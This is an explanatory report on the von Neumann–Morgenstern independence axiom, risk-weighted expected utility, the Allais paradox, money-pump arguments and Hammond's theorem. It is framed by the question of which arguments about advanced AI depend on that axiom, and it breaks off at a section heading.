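# Which arguments about AI risk depend on the independence axiom

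## What does the independence axiom say, and what is left without it?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible result a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, and takes the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its usual foundation in 1944 by deriving this rule from a few conditions on preferences. The derivation relies most heavily on one of them, the independence axiom. People who write about the risks of advanced AI often start from the finished theory, describing a capable future system as an expected utility maximizer and reasoning from there about what it would do. In December 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, complained on the discussion forum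 LessWrong that utility theory was "assumed all over the place, without tracking the dependency".

Garrabrant's objection to expected utility theory concerned how an agent should treat possibilities that its observations have ruled out, which is a separate issue from the complaint about bookkeeping. An argument about AI may rely on all of the theory or only on a small part that survives without independence. The LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which quotes Garrabrant at length, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which seemed indispensable until mathematicians worked out geometry without it. The comparison holds only up to a point. Dropping independence leaves many decision rules, some sensible and some silly, so whether an argument about AI still works depends on which other conditions are kept.

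### Outcomes, lotteries and policies

An outcome is a final result that the agent cares about. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Economists often describe outcomes only as sums of money. This difference causes considerable problems later on.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 60% chance of winning $50, a 30% chance of winning $80 and a 10% chance of winning nothing. The prizes can themselves be lotteries. In that case, the theory assumes that the agent multiplies the probabilities and treats a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize as a 25% chance of that prize.

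A policy is a plan that specifies what the agent does after every possible observation. An example is "Check the forecast; if it predicts rain, take the train, otherwise cycle." Given the probabilities of the forecast and of the weather, this policy yields a single lottery over ways of arriving at work.

A complete ordering is a transitive ranking in which the agent can compare any two items, ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the theorem that, for a finite set of items, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. "Ordinal" means that only the order of the numbers matters, so averaging them makes no sense. For example, suppose one pair of prizes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 10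 keeps the order the same but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's. An agent can therefore maximize a utility function without maximizing expected utility, though loose talk about "utility maximizers" often conflates the two.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Write A ≻ B for a strict preference for A over B, A ≿ B for a preference that may be a tie, and pA + (1−p)C for the lottery with chance p of A and otherwise C. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms then concern any lotteries A, B and C:

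- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that even the smallest chance of them is not worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the many people who balk at risking death for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

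The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when the probability-weighted sum of u is at least as high for A as for B. The function is unique once someone picks a zero and a unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof in Lean 4, starting from the strict form of independence above. It also proves that this form is equivalent to the classical one.

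The numbers come from preferences over lotteries. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. That number reflects the person's willingness to gamble and need not match how much they enjoy Bangkok. They also need not have computed it before choosing, since the theorem guarantees only that their preferences fit the formula.

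### What independence adds

Remove independence and keep the other three axioms, with continuity in a slightly stronger form, and the agent's preferences over lotteries still have a numerical representation. As *On The Independence Axiom* points out, a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu secures this much. There is a function V that gives each lottery a score, and the agent prefers higher scores. What has gone is any guarantee about the shape of V. Independence forces V, suitably scaled, to be linear in probabilities:

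V(pA + (1−p)C) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(C).

One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something that good or better, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. A 20% chance of $100 dominates both a 10% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $90. Preferring the dominating lottery requires a ranking of the outcomes but no attitude to risk.

Every lottery over three outcomes, a best, a middling and a worst, can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with the chance of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical axis. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) use this triangle in *Ever Since Allais* to separate what the axioms contribute. Ordering and continuity give indifference curves that never cross. Stochastic dominance means that lotteries get better up and to the left. Independence makes the curves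 parallel straight lines.

Independence makes the indifference curves straight. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, mixing B into both leaves it indifferent between B and every mixture of A and B, so the whole segment from A to B lies on one indifference curve. The curves are also parallel, because mixing a third lottery C into both A and B in the same proportion shrinks the segment and moves it toward C without turning it, and the agent must be indifferent along the new segment too. If the best, middle and worst outcomes have utilities 1, u and 0, every line has slope u/(1−u), and this number fully describes the agent's attitude to risk in that triangle.

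Because the score is linear, a mixture's score is a weighted average of its parts' scores and lies between them. An agent that obeys independence therefore never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts, a consequence that comes up often in arguments about agents. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses the standard counterexample, a parent who has one car and two children and would rather toss a coin for the car than give it outright to either child. If the parent even slightly prefers giving the car to the daughter over giving it to the son, then giving it to her for certain dominates the toss. A parent who still prefers to toss violates stochastic dominance as well as independence, at least when the only outcomes are "daughter gets the car" and "son gets the car".

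An agent can also give up independence without preferring to randomize. Some weaker theories, which Eddie Dekel and Soo Hong Chew developed in the 1980s, keep the indifference lines straight but let them fan out instead of running parallel, so a mixture of two options still ranks between them.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais described the most famous violation of independence in 1953. It involves two separate choices. The first is between $1 million for sure (L1) and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (L2). The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million (L3) and a 10% chance of $5 million (L4), with nothing otherwise. Most people choose L1 over L2 and L4 over L3.

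No utility function fits both choices. Choosing L1 over L2 means u($1M) > 0.89u($1M) + 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0). Subtracting 0.89u($1M) from each side gives 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0). Choosing L4 over L3 gives the reverse inequality.

Plenty of rules do fit both, and the one with the most developed philosophical defence is risk-weighted expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed it in 2013, generalizing earlier work by the economist John Quiggin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the formula. Rank the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, since the agent is certain to do at least that well. Then, for each step up the ranking, add the gain in utility multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that far:

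REU = u₁ + Σ r(Pᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summing from i = 2,

where Pᵢ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as the i-th. The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², gains that arrive only in the luckier cases count for less than their probability, which makes the agent cautious in a way that has nothing to do with how quickly it tires of money.

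With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and r(p) = p², the four lotteries have the following values.

| Lottery | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: $1M for sure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L2: 89% $1M, 10% $5M, 1% nothing | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L3: 11% $1M | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
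| L4: 10% $5M | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted agent chooses L1 by a small margin and L4 by a large one, and most people make the same choices. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities chooses L2 and L4.

The p² agent violates independence because its preference between two options changes when the same chance of $1 million is added to both. L1 and L2 share an 89% chance of $1 million. In the remaining 11% of cases, L1 pays $1 million and L2 gives a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Given only those two options, the agent prefers the gamble by about 1.65 to 1. It still prefers the gamble when both are mixed with an 89% chance of nothing, which gives L4 and L3. When both are mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million instead, which gives L1 and L2, it prefers L1.

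The score still respects stochastic dominance. A dominating lottery has chances Pᵢ at least as high as the other lottery's at every step, and since r never decreases, its score cannot be lower. If r is strictly increasing, as p² is, its score is strictly higher. Neither L1 nor L2 dominates the other, because L1 has the better chance of at least $1 million and L2 has the better chance of $5 million, as the middle columns of the table show.

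The same rule can also break the pattern for mixtures, in either direction. With r(p) = p², a sure utility of 1/4 ties with an even chance of 1 or 0, since both score 0.25, but a coin toss between those two options scores 0.1875. With r(p) = √p, which overweights better outcomes, a sure utility of 1/2 ties with a quarter chance of 1 (otherwise 0), and a coin toss between them scores about 0.57. An agent using √p therefore strictly prefers this mixture to both of its parts, yet it never chooses a dominated lottery.

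Maximin is the extreme case, in which r(p) is 0 for every p below 1 and the agent considers only a lottery's worst possible outcome. The agent prefers L1 to L2 and is indifferent between L3 and L4, since either may yield nothing. Maximin violates independence differently from the p² agent. Adding the same chance of another lottery to both options never reverses a maximin agent's preference, but a bad enough addition makes the agent indifferent. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes a weak version of independence, which forbids only reversals, from the strong version in the list above. Maximin satisfies the weak version, which does not yield expected utility even when combined with the other three axioms. Maximin also violates continuity and only partly satisfies stochastic dominance. It never strictly prefers a dominated lottery, but it is indifferent between a 10% and a 50% chance of a prize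 when the alternative to the prize is nothing.

Whether any of these agents is rational is also disputed. Much of the dispute is about money pumps, which are known sequences of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The theory is still changing, and Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) adapts Buchak's weighting function further.

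### Finer outcomes

On Gustafsson's definition of an outcome, L1 in the table above is also a gamble, because someone who wins $1 million for sure still does not know how life will turn out. This makes no difference to expected utility, since averaging over the later uncertainty first or last gives the same total, but it does affect risk-weighted utility. Suppose that after the lottery an unrelated coin toss raises or lowers the agent's final utility by a half. With r(p) = p², L1 now scores 0.75 and L2 about 0.79, while L3 scores about −0.189 and L4 −0.185. The agent therefore takes L2 and L4, like an expected utility maximizer, and no longer makes the Allais choices. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) responds to a similar worry from Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg about whether the theory really accounts for those choices. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the example shows that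 the same independence-violating rule can lead to different choices depending on how finely a situation is described.

Defenders of independence can also redescribe the outcomes. The "nothing" in L2 may not be the same outcome as the "nothing" in L4. Someone who gets nothing after choosing L2 has given up a certain million and will be disappointed, whereas someone who gets nothing after choosing L4 was probably going to get nothing anyway. If the disappointment counts as part of the outcome, the two inequalities no longer contradict each other, because u($0) is a different quantity in each. With the utilities in the table, "nothing, having turned down a million" needs a utility below −9, so the disappointment would have to be more than nine times as bad as the million is good. If $5 million has a utility of 1.2 instead of 2, any utility below −1 is enough.

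*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) develops the idea formally, using a different Allais pair. People prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options. These choices violate independence if outcomes include only the sums people receive, but not if outcomes also record what the other options would have paid.

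The redescription defence has some merit, since people do care about what might have been, but it has no obvious limit. If every difference of context may count as a difference of outcome, then no behaviour can violate independence, and expected utility theory becomes, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "effectively vacuous or impotent as a standard of rationality". Cyclic preferences can be defended in the same way, so the problem is not specific to independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That is a sensible principle for a theory of rationality, but it makes the content of independence depend on a prior judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about, and people who find the Allais choices reasonable will make that judgement differently.

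*On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes an abstract version of the axiom from an applied one. In the abstract version, outcomes are described in so much detail that the axiom holds by construction. The applied version is about money, lives or years lived, and people's actual choices refute it. An argument about AI can get predictions from the axiom only if it describes outcomes the same way throughout. Before asking whether the argument needs independence, we have to settle whether its outcomes are amounts of some resource, final states of the world, or complete histories of everything that happened.

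### A scale of assumptions

Without independence, there are at least two weaker theories of what it means for an agent to have consistent preferences, and they are not equivalent.

An agent can have a complete ordering over lotteries and still choose dominated ones. Allais proposed scoring a lottery by its expected utility plus a term for its riskiness, built from the standard deviation and skewness of the utilities. A simpler rule of this kind, mean utility minus standard deviation, gives every lottery a number, so the ordering is complete and transitive. But a sure utility of 0 scores 0, while a 1% chance of 1 and otherwise 0 scores about 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09, so the agent chooses the sure 0 even though the other lottery is never worse and might be better.

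Prospect theory in its original 1979 form, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed to describe human choices, has the same difficulty for a different reason. It replaces each outcome's probability p with a weight π(p), and lecture slides from Duke University (2024) show that for weights of the proposed shape, 2π(p) is greater than π(2p) for some p. Two small chances then count for more than one chance of twice the size. If that holds at 10%, someone who follows the formula can prefer a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100 plus a 10% chance of $99 to one with a 20% chance of $100. Quiggin's ranking of outcomes, which Buchak's rule also uses, avoids this.

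The reverse is also possible. An agent might rank all outcomes and refuse every dominated lottery, yet have no view on how L1 compares with L2, neither of which dominates the other.

Even reasonably competent choosers can violate ordering or stochastic dominance. Dembo and colleagues gave each subject 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely states. They measured how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices became consistent with a given theory. Allowing for shrinkage of up to 5%, 63.1% of subjects were consistent with maximizing some utility function, 28.0% with maximizing one that respects stochastic dominance, and 16.1% with expected utility. For 85.1% of subjects, the departure from ordering and dominance together was larger than the additional departure from independence. These results come from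 people in a laboratory and settle nothing about machines, but they are a reason not to treat independence as the only doubtful axiom.

Sorting the arguments about AI therefore takes a scale with more than two marks on it.

| Level | What the argument assumes | A rule that meets the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ranking of outcomes, plus stochastic dominance | Reject dominated lotteries and leave other comparisons open |
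| 2 | A complete ordering over lotteries, or only over the policies of one problem | Mean utility minus standard deviation; risk-weighted utility; maximin |
| 3 | The full vNM axioms | Expected utility, with any utility function |
| 4 | More than vNM, such as additive rewards | Expected utility, where utility is the sum of rewards at each step |

Neither level 1 nor level 2 implies the other. Level 3 implies both, since an expected utility maximizer is a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p and so never takes a dominated lottery. Risk-weighted utility with a strictly increasing r satisfies levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, so it is the best test case for whether an argument needs independence. Maximin is a harsher test, but a conclusion may fail for maximin because maximin is indifferent to better odds or violates continuity, rather than because it violates independence.

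Level 2 has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is an ordering over all lotteries, which constrains how the agent's choices in different situations relate to each other. The weaker version, which is enough for some arguments, orders only the policies available in one problem and doesn't constrain what the agent would prefer if the problem changed.

Level 4 is included because writers on AI frequently assume more than von Neumann and Morgenstern did. The vNM theorem allows utility to be any function of the outcome. Suppose an outcome is a two-day history, and an agent wants to work on exactly one of the two days, giving utility 1 to "work, rest" and "rest, work" and 0 to the other two histories. Its preferences over lotteries can satisfy all four axioms. But they can't be represented by adding a reward for what happens on the first day to a reward for what happens on the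 second. If they could, the utilities of "work, rest" and "rest, work" would have the same total as those of "work, work" and "rest, rest", but the first total is 2 and the second is 0. If a conclusion about AI holds only for agents whose utility is a sum of rewards of this kind, then the vNM axioms aren't enough to support it, even with independence.

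## Can an agent that violates independence be exploited?

The most common defence of independence is that an agent that violates it can be made to lose money for certain. The standard example splits the first Allais choice into two stages. With an 89% chance, the agent receives $1 million and has no choice to make. With an 11% chance, it must choose between $1 million and a gamble that has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million and otherwise pays nothing. Outcomes are final sums of money, and the agent knows the whole arrangement in advance, including the probabilities.

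The agent has two possible policies, which differ only in what it does if the choice comes up. If its policy is to take the million, it gets $1 million for sure, which is the lottery L1. If its policy is to gamble, it has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, which is L2. The table gives the value of each option for the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² and for an expected utility maximizer, again with utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

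| | Take the million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted, before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Risk-weighted, once the choice comes up | 1 | 1.653 |
| Expected utility, before the draw | 1 | 1.09 |
| Expected utility, once the choice comes up | 1 | 1.818 |

The risk-weighted agent plans to take the million, but if the choice comes up, it prefers to gamble. Its utilities haven't changed, and nothing has happened that it didn't plan for. Only the probabilities that r is applied to have changed. Before the draw, the agent has a 10% chance of $5 million, which r converts to a weight of 1%, too little to make up for giving up a certain $1 million. Once the choice comes up, the chance of $5 million is 91%, which r converts to a weight of 83%.

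An expected utility maximizer cannot get into this position. Because its score is linear in the probabilities, the gap between the two policies before the draw (0.09) is 11% of the gap if the choice comes up (0.818). The two gaps always have the same sign, so the plan and the later choice agree.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

A naive chooser picks whichever available policy looks best at the moment, without considering whether it will follow through. In the tree above, a naive risk-weighted agent plans to take the million but changes its mind if the choice comes up, so it ends up with L2, which it ranked below L1. This is not yet a sure loss, because the agent may win $5 million.

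An exploiter can turn this into a certain loss. Suppose the agent starts with L2, which gives it the gamble in the 11% branch. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to replace the gamble with $1 million, for a fee that lowers the agent's utility by 0.005 whatever happens. The agent expects to end up with a sure 0.995, which beats 0.9901, so it pays. If the 11% branch comes up, the exploiter offers the gamble back for a second fee, and the agent pays again. It now holds what it started with, minus two fees. In the other 89% of cases, it has paid one fee for a change that made no difference.

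An agent can avoid this scheme by planning ahead. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, reasoning backwards from the last decision. It sees that it would buy the gamble back, so paying the first fee would gain it nothing, and it keeps L2 for free. To account for this kind of escape, *Money-Pump Arguments* requires a convincing money pump to work on an agent that knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, since an agent that loses to someone who knows more isn't necessarily irrational.

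The sophisticated chooser loses money on a different offer. In the original tree, the agent will have $1 million in either branch and may swap it for the gamble in the 11% branch at no charge. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to cancel the option to swap, again for a fee worth 0.005. The agent reasons that if it refuses, it will gamble when the choice comes up, so refusing is worth 0.9901. Paying leaves it with a sure prize worth 0.995, so it pays. Yet refusing the offer and then keeping the million in both branches would have been worth 1. If the agent's utility is linear between $0 and $1 million, it has given up $5,000, and it would have paid anything up to $9,900.

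The naive agent does not pay in this tree, because it expects to take the million and sees no reason to buy protection against its own later choice. If it gets the chance, it gambles instead.

### Why the payment counts as a money pump

The sophisticated agent may still count as exploited, even though it makes only one payment and never goes back on a plan. *On The Independence Axiom* originally said that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because their plans allow for their later changes of mind. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is a money pump. A sophisticated chooser does this when it settles for a worse plan because it expects to abandon a better one.

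The essay's author agreed and added a note saying that sophisticated choice is "really exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not". (The next section discusses resolute choosers, who would commit to the million at the start and keep to it.) The original claim is still partly right, because foresight protects the agent from paying twice to get back to where it started, though not from paying once to avoid its own later choice.

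One could also defend the agent by denying that the free policy was ever available to it. Before the draw, the agent cannot make its later self turn down the gamble, so perhaps a sure million was not among its real options and 0.995 was the best it could get. Lara Buchak and several other philosophers have argued along these lines about money pumps. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the money pump is meant to show a fault in the agent's preferences, not in its first choice, which is sensible given those preferences. Nothing outside the agent prevents it from getting the million for free, and an agent that preferred the million at both stages would have kept it.

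This reply seems right, but how badly off such an agent would be also depends on the size of the loss. In the Allais tree, the exploiter can take at most 0.0099 in utility, because at any higher price the agent would rather refuse and end up with L2. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose much more. Gustafsson describes a tree in which an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays more than $1 million at the first step, provided that its preferences remain cyclic when the exploiter adds small sums to the options. The size of the loss doesn't matter for Gustafsson's argument, since any payment for something the agent could have kept would show that its preferences are irrational.

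The exploiter also has to know what other risks the agent faces. If an unrelated coin toss is still to come, as in the previous section, the risk-weighted agent already prefers L2 to L1 before the draw. It then plans to gamble, does so if the choice comes up, and doesn't pay anyone to stop it. The exploiter can no longer profit from this decision tree, though other trees might still work.

### Hammond's theorem

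The economist Peter Hammond published the best-known formal argument from decision trees to independence in 1988. It involves no exploiter and no loss of money. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the result for trees with known probabilities. It concerns rules of behaviour that name at least one acceptable move at each decision point of a tree, and it places three conditions on them:

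- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree whose endpoints are outcomes from some given set.
- Consistency: at any decision point, the rule accepts the same moves whether it is applied to the whole tree or only to the part that still lies ahead.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, however different the trees look.

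The theorem is that any rule meeting these three conditions selects the best available lotteries according to a complete and transitive ordering that obeys independence. Conversely, any such ordering gives a rule that meets all three, so the conditions impose no further restrictions.

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the theorem shows that an agent obeys independence if it follows its plans ("dynamic consistency") and chooses at each point only by what is still possible ("consequentialism"). This summary is sound, but its labels do not match Hammond's. Hammond calls choosing only by what is still possible "consistency". Following one's plans comes from his "consequentialism", because a single choice among whole policies makes the same lotteries available as the tree does.

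The proof derives independence as follows. Suppose that the rule selects only A when the options are A and B. Now suppose that a chance event comes first, so that the agent chooses between A and B with probability p and otherwise gets C. By consistency, the rule still selects A, so behaviour in this tree leads to pA + (1−p)C. A direct choice between pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C offers the same lotteries as the tree, so by consequentialism the rule must select the first. Mixing both options with the same C, whatever C is, therefore does not change the preference for A. A sophisticated risk-weighted agent violates consequentialism. It selects L1 in a direct choice between L1 and L2, but its behaviour in the two-stage tree leads to L2.

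The proof also relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that an agent multiplies probabilities along the branches and cares only about the final probability of each outcome. Hammond builds this into the definition of which lotteries a tree makes available. Without it, an agent can violate independence and still follow its plans. Suppose that in its calculation before the draw, the risk-weighted agent values the late gamble at 1.653, the value it will assign when the choice comes up. Planning to gamble is then worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008, so the agent plans to gamble and does. It still prefers L1 to L2 when each is a single draw.

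An agent that takes this way out values the same odds at 1.008 if they come in two draws and at 0.9901 if they come in one. An exploiter could therefore charge it a fee to conduct L2 in two stages, with the same prize for every possible result. If the agent has no reason to care how many draws there are, it has again paid for something it could have kept for free.

The ordering's completeness follows almost directly from requiring the rule to always name at least one acceptable move. Given any two lotteries, the rule accepts one or both, and the theorem treats accepting both as a tie. But an agent that found the two incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way. Anthony DiGiovanni raised this issue about a plain-language summary of the theorem, and Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, agreed that the theorem shows only that behaviour can be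 represented as if the agent had a complete ranking.

An unrestricted domain is a strong assumption too, because it lets the proof attach any outcome to any branch of a decision tree. If "nothing, having turned down a sure million" counts as an outcome, the proof can't attach it to a tree that never offers a sure million. Hammond accepts that consequentialism has content only once someone specifies a set of outcomes, so the theorem does not settle how finely to describe them.

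Hammond adds a fourth condition to get from independence to expected utility, that acceptable behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities. An agent that maximises the chance of the best outcome, and considers the chance of the second-best only to break ties, satisfies the first three conditions but has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Later work examines the argument in more detail. In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Zank distinguish dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of sequential choice, and show that all three follow from a single consequentialist hypothesis when it applies to the remaining parts of decision trees as well as to whole trees. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, the philosopher Katie Steele criticizes Hammond's argument and then constructs a related one that is closer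 to a money pump.

Hammond's theorem does not explain why an agent should accept all three conditions. An agent that violates independence has to give up at least one of them, but the theorem does not show that it will be worse off as a result. Consequentialism in particular is a strong condition, since it requires the same result in every pair of decision trees that make the same lotteries available. A money-pump argument can use the weaker condition that the agent never pay for what it could have kept.

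### Gustafsson's premises

The money pump for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* has the same shape as the Allais tree above. Take any agent that prefers A to B but prefers pB + (1−p)C to pA + (1−p)C. In the Allais tree, A is the gamble, B and C are both $1 million, and p is 0.11. The agent starts out with pB + (1−p)C and can pay a fee to keep it in a slightly worse form. If it refuses, then with probability p it gets a free offer to swap B for A. It would accept that offer, so refusing really means ending up with pA + (1−p)C, and the agent pays the fee. Gustafsson lists six premises behind the conclusion that such preferences are irrational:

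- Some fee is small enough. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers the first after some small loss.
- The agent uses backward induction. It predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- Only what lies ahead matters. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept by turning down every offer.
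- The tree is possible.
- Preferences that force an agent into irrational conduct in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

The first premise might fail for an agent that cares only about indivisible things, such as whole coins. Gustafsson suggests that such an agent could pay with a small chance of losing a coin.

Backward induction is controversial because it can require an agent to trust its future rationality even after it has made a mistake. Here, the argument requires only that the agent trust itself as long as it has done nothing irrational, because it pays at the first decision point and has no further choices to make.

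The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed another way to use foresight: agents should avoid, where possible, any option that may lead to a lottery they would not have picked in a single choice among all the policies. In the Allais tree this rule gives no guidance, because both first moves break it. Paying leads to 0.995 and refusing leads to 0.9901, and the agent would have picked neither over 1. It therefore goes back to comparing the two, and it pays.

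The argument relies most on its third and fourth premises, which are in tension. The third is that the agent should judge its options at a late decision point by what it can still get. The fourth is that it must not end up with something worse than a policy it could have followed from the beginning. Johanna Thoma has objected to combining backward induction with a principle that judges policies from the start, since each makes sense under a different view of what an agent is trying to achieve. Backward induction fits the view that the agent's aim at any moment is whatever it most prefers among the lotteries still open, while judging policies from the start fits the view that its preferences among the lotteries open at the start fix its aims for good. At the late choice in the Allais tree, the agent should take the gamble on the first view and the million on the second.

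Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for an agent with expected utility preferences, so we can accept both, and an agent that is forced to violate one of them is irrational. This is a good reason to find independence attractive, but a weaker reason for someone who accepts only one of the standards to adopt the other, and most people who reject independence accept only one. Resolute choosers keep the fourth premise and reject the third.

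Another worry is that money-pump arguments would also condemn agents with flawless preferences, since even they can do badly if the series of offers never ends. Suppose an exploiter offers the agent a little more money at each step, but takes it all back with an extra charge if the agent never stops. Each step looks like an improvement, but taking them all guarantees a loss. Gustafsson replies that an agent using backward induction cannot be required to take them all, because an agent that expected to accept every later offer would refuse the first. It will still miss out on some money wherever it stops. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but does not treat failure to collect a sure gain as one. The sophisticated agent in the Allais tree does pay, so this distinction does not help it.

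None of the six premises requires completeness, but they establish only the weak version of independence, which is not enough for expected utility. If an agent prefers A to B, the weak version forbids it from reversing that preference when the same chance of C is mixed into both. The strong version also forbids it from becoming indifferent between the two mixtures or unable to compare them.

If the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C, Gustafsson also assumes stochastic dominance and transitivity. A⁻ is a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to B. By dominance, the agent prefers pA + (1−p)C to pA⁻ + (1−p)C, so by transitivity it also prefers pB + (1−p)C to pA⁻ + (1−p)C. It therefore prefers A⁻ to B but reverses that preference when each is mixed with C, and the original money pump applies. A maximin agent can reject the dominance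 step, because if C contains the worst outcome, the agent does not care whether the rest of the lottery contains A or A⁻. The case against maximin therefore depends on dominance as much as on exploitation.

Gustafsson has to assume completeness to deal with an agent that cannot compare the two mixtures. The book defends completeness with a separate money pump, and a later section of this report discusses that argument's premises in connection with goal-directedness. If that argument fails, this argument for the strong version fails too, although an agent that actually reverses its preferences can still be exploited.

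### A pump for the Allais choices alone

The two-stage tree works against the risk-weighted agent because the agent strictly prefers the gamble to the million when the choice comes up. Someone could make both of Allais's choices, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, without having a settled preference between the gamble and the million. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a different tree for exploiting that person.

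A fair coin decides whether the agent will hold L3 or L2. The exploiter will offer to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. Either exchange costs two small fees, and the agent would accept it because it prefers the new lottery. Before the toss, the agent has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Accepting whichever exchange is offered leaves these chances unchanged and the agent two fees poorer. A sophisticated agent will therefore pay the exploiter a single fee to go away if the exploiter offers this before the toss.

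For the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p², two fees worth 0.003 each are small enough, since its preference for L1 over L2 is worth 0.0099 and its preference for L4 over L3 is worth 0.0079. The argument needs one more premise than the weak version, a mild form of dominance on which the agent prefers a lottery to the same lottery with every prize reduced. Risk-averse agents have no reason to reject this premise, and Buchak accepts a stronger one. This argument also doesn't assume completeness.

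The established result is that an agent can lose for certain in some decision trees if it chooses step by step, will pay a small price for what it prefers, and reverses a preference when the same chance of something else is mixed into both options. Given this result, Gustafsson's last premise implies that such an agent is irrational whatever situation it is in, even if only one such tree is possible. Predicting how an agent will fare also requires knowing how often anyone makes it such offers, whether they know its preferences well enough to choose the right tree, and whether it actually chooses step by step.

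## Must an agent that chooses whole policies obey independence?

The money pumps in the previous section work on agents that decide afresh at each step. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) defended resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best whole policy at the start and carries it out. The book derives independence from several plausible conditions on choice over time, argues that these conditions can conflict, and concludes that the usual foundations fail once the conditions are weakened enough to remove the conflict.

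Before the draw in the two-stage Allais tree, a resolute risk-weighted agent adopts the policy of taking the million, and it keeps to that policy if the choice comes up. When the exploiter offers to charge a fee to cancel the option to swap, the agent refuses, because it can get the million without paying.

The same reasoning protects any agent with a complete ordering over lotteries, provided it knows the decision problem in advance and has finitely many policies. Each policy yields one lottery, so at least one policy is at least as good as every other. To pump the agent, an exploiter must get it to follow a policy that leads to some lottery minus a fee when another available policy leads to the same lottery without the fee. An agent that would rather keep the fee never picks the policy with the fee. This argument doesn't use independence, and it requires an ordering only over the lotteries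 that the agent's policies lead to.

### Sticking to the plan

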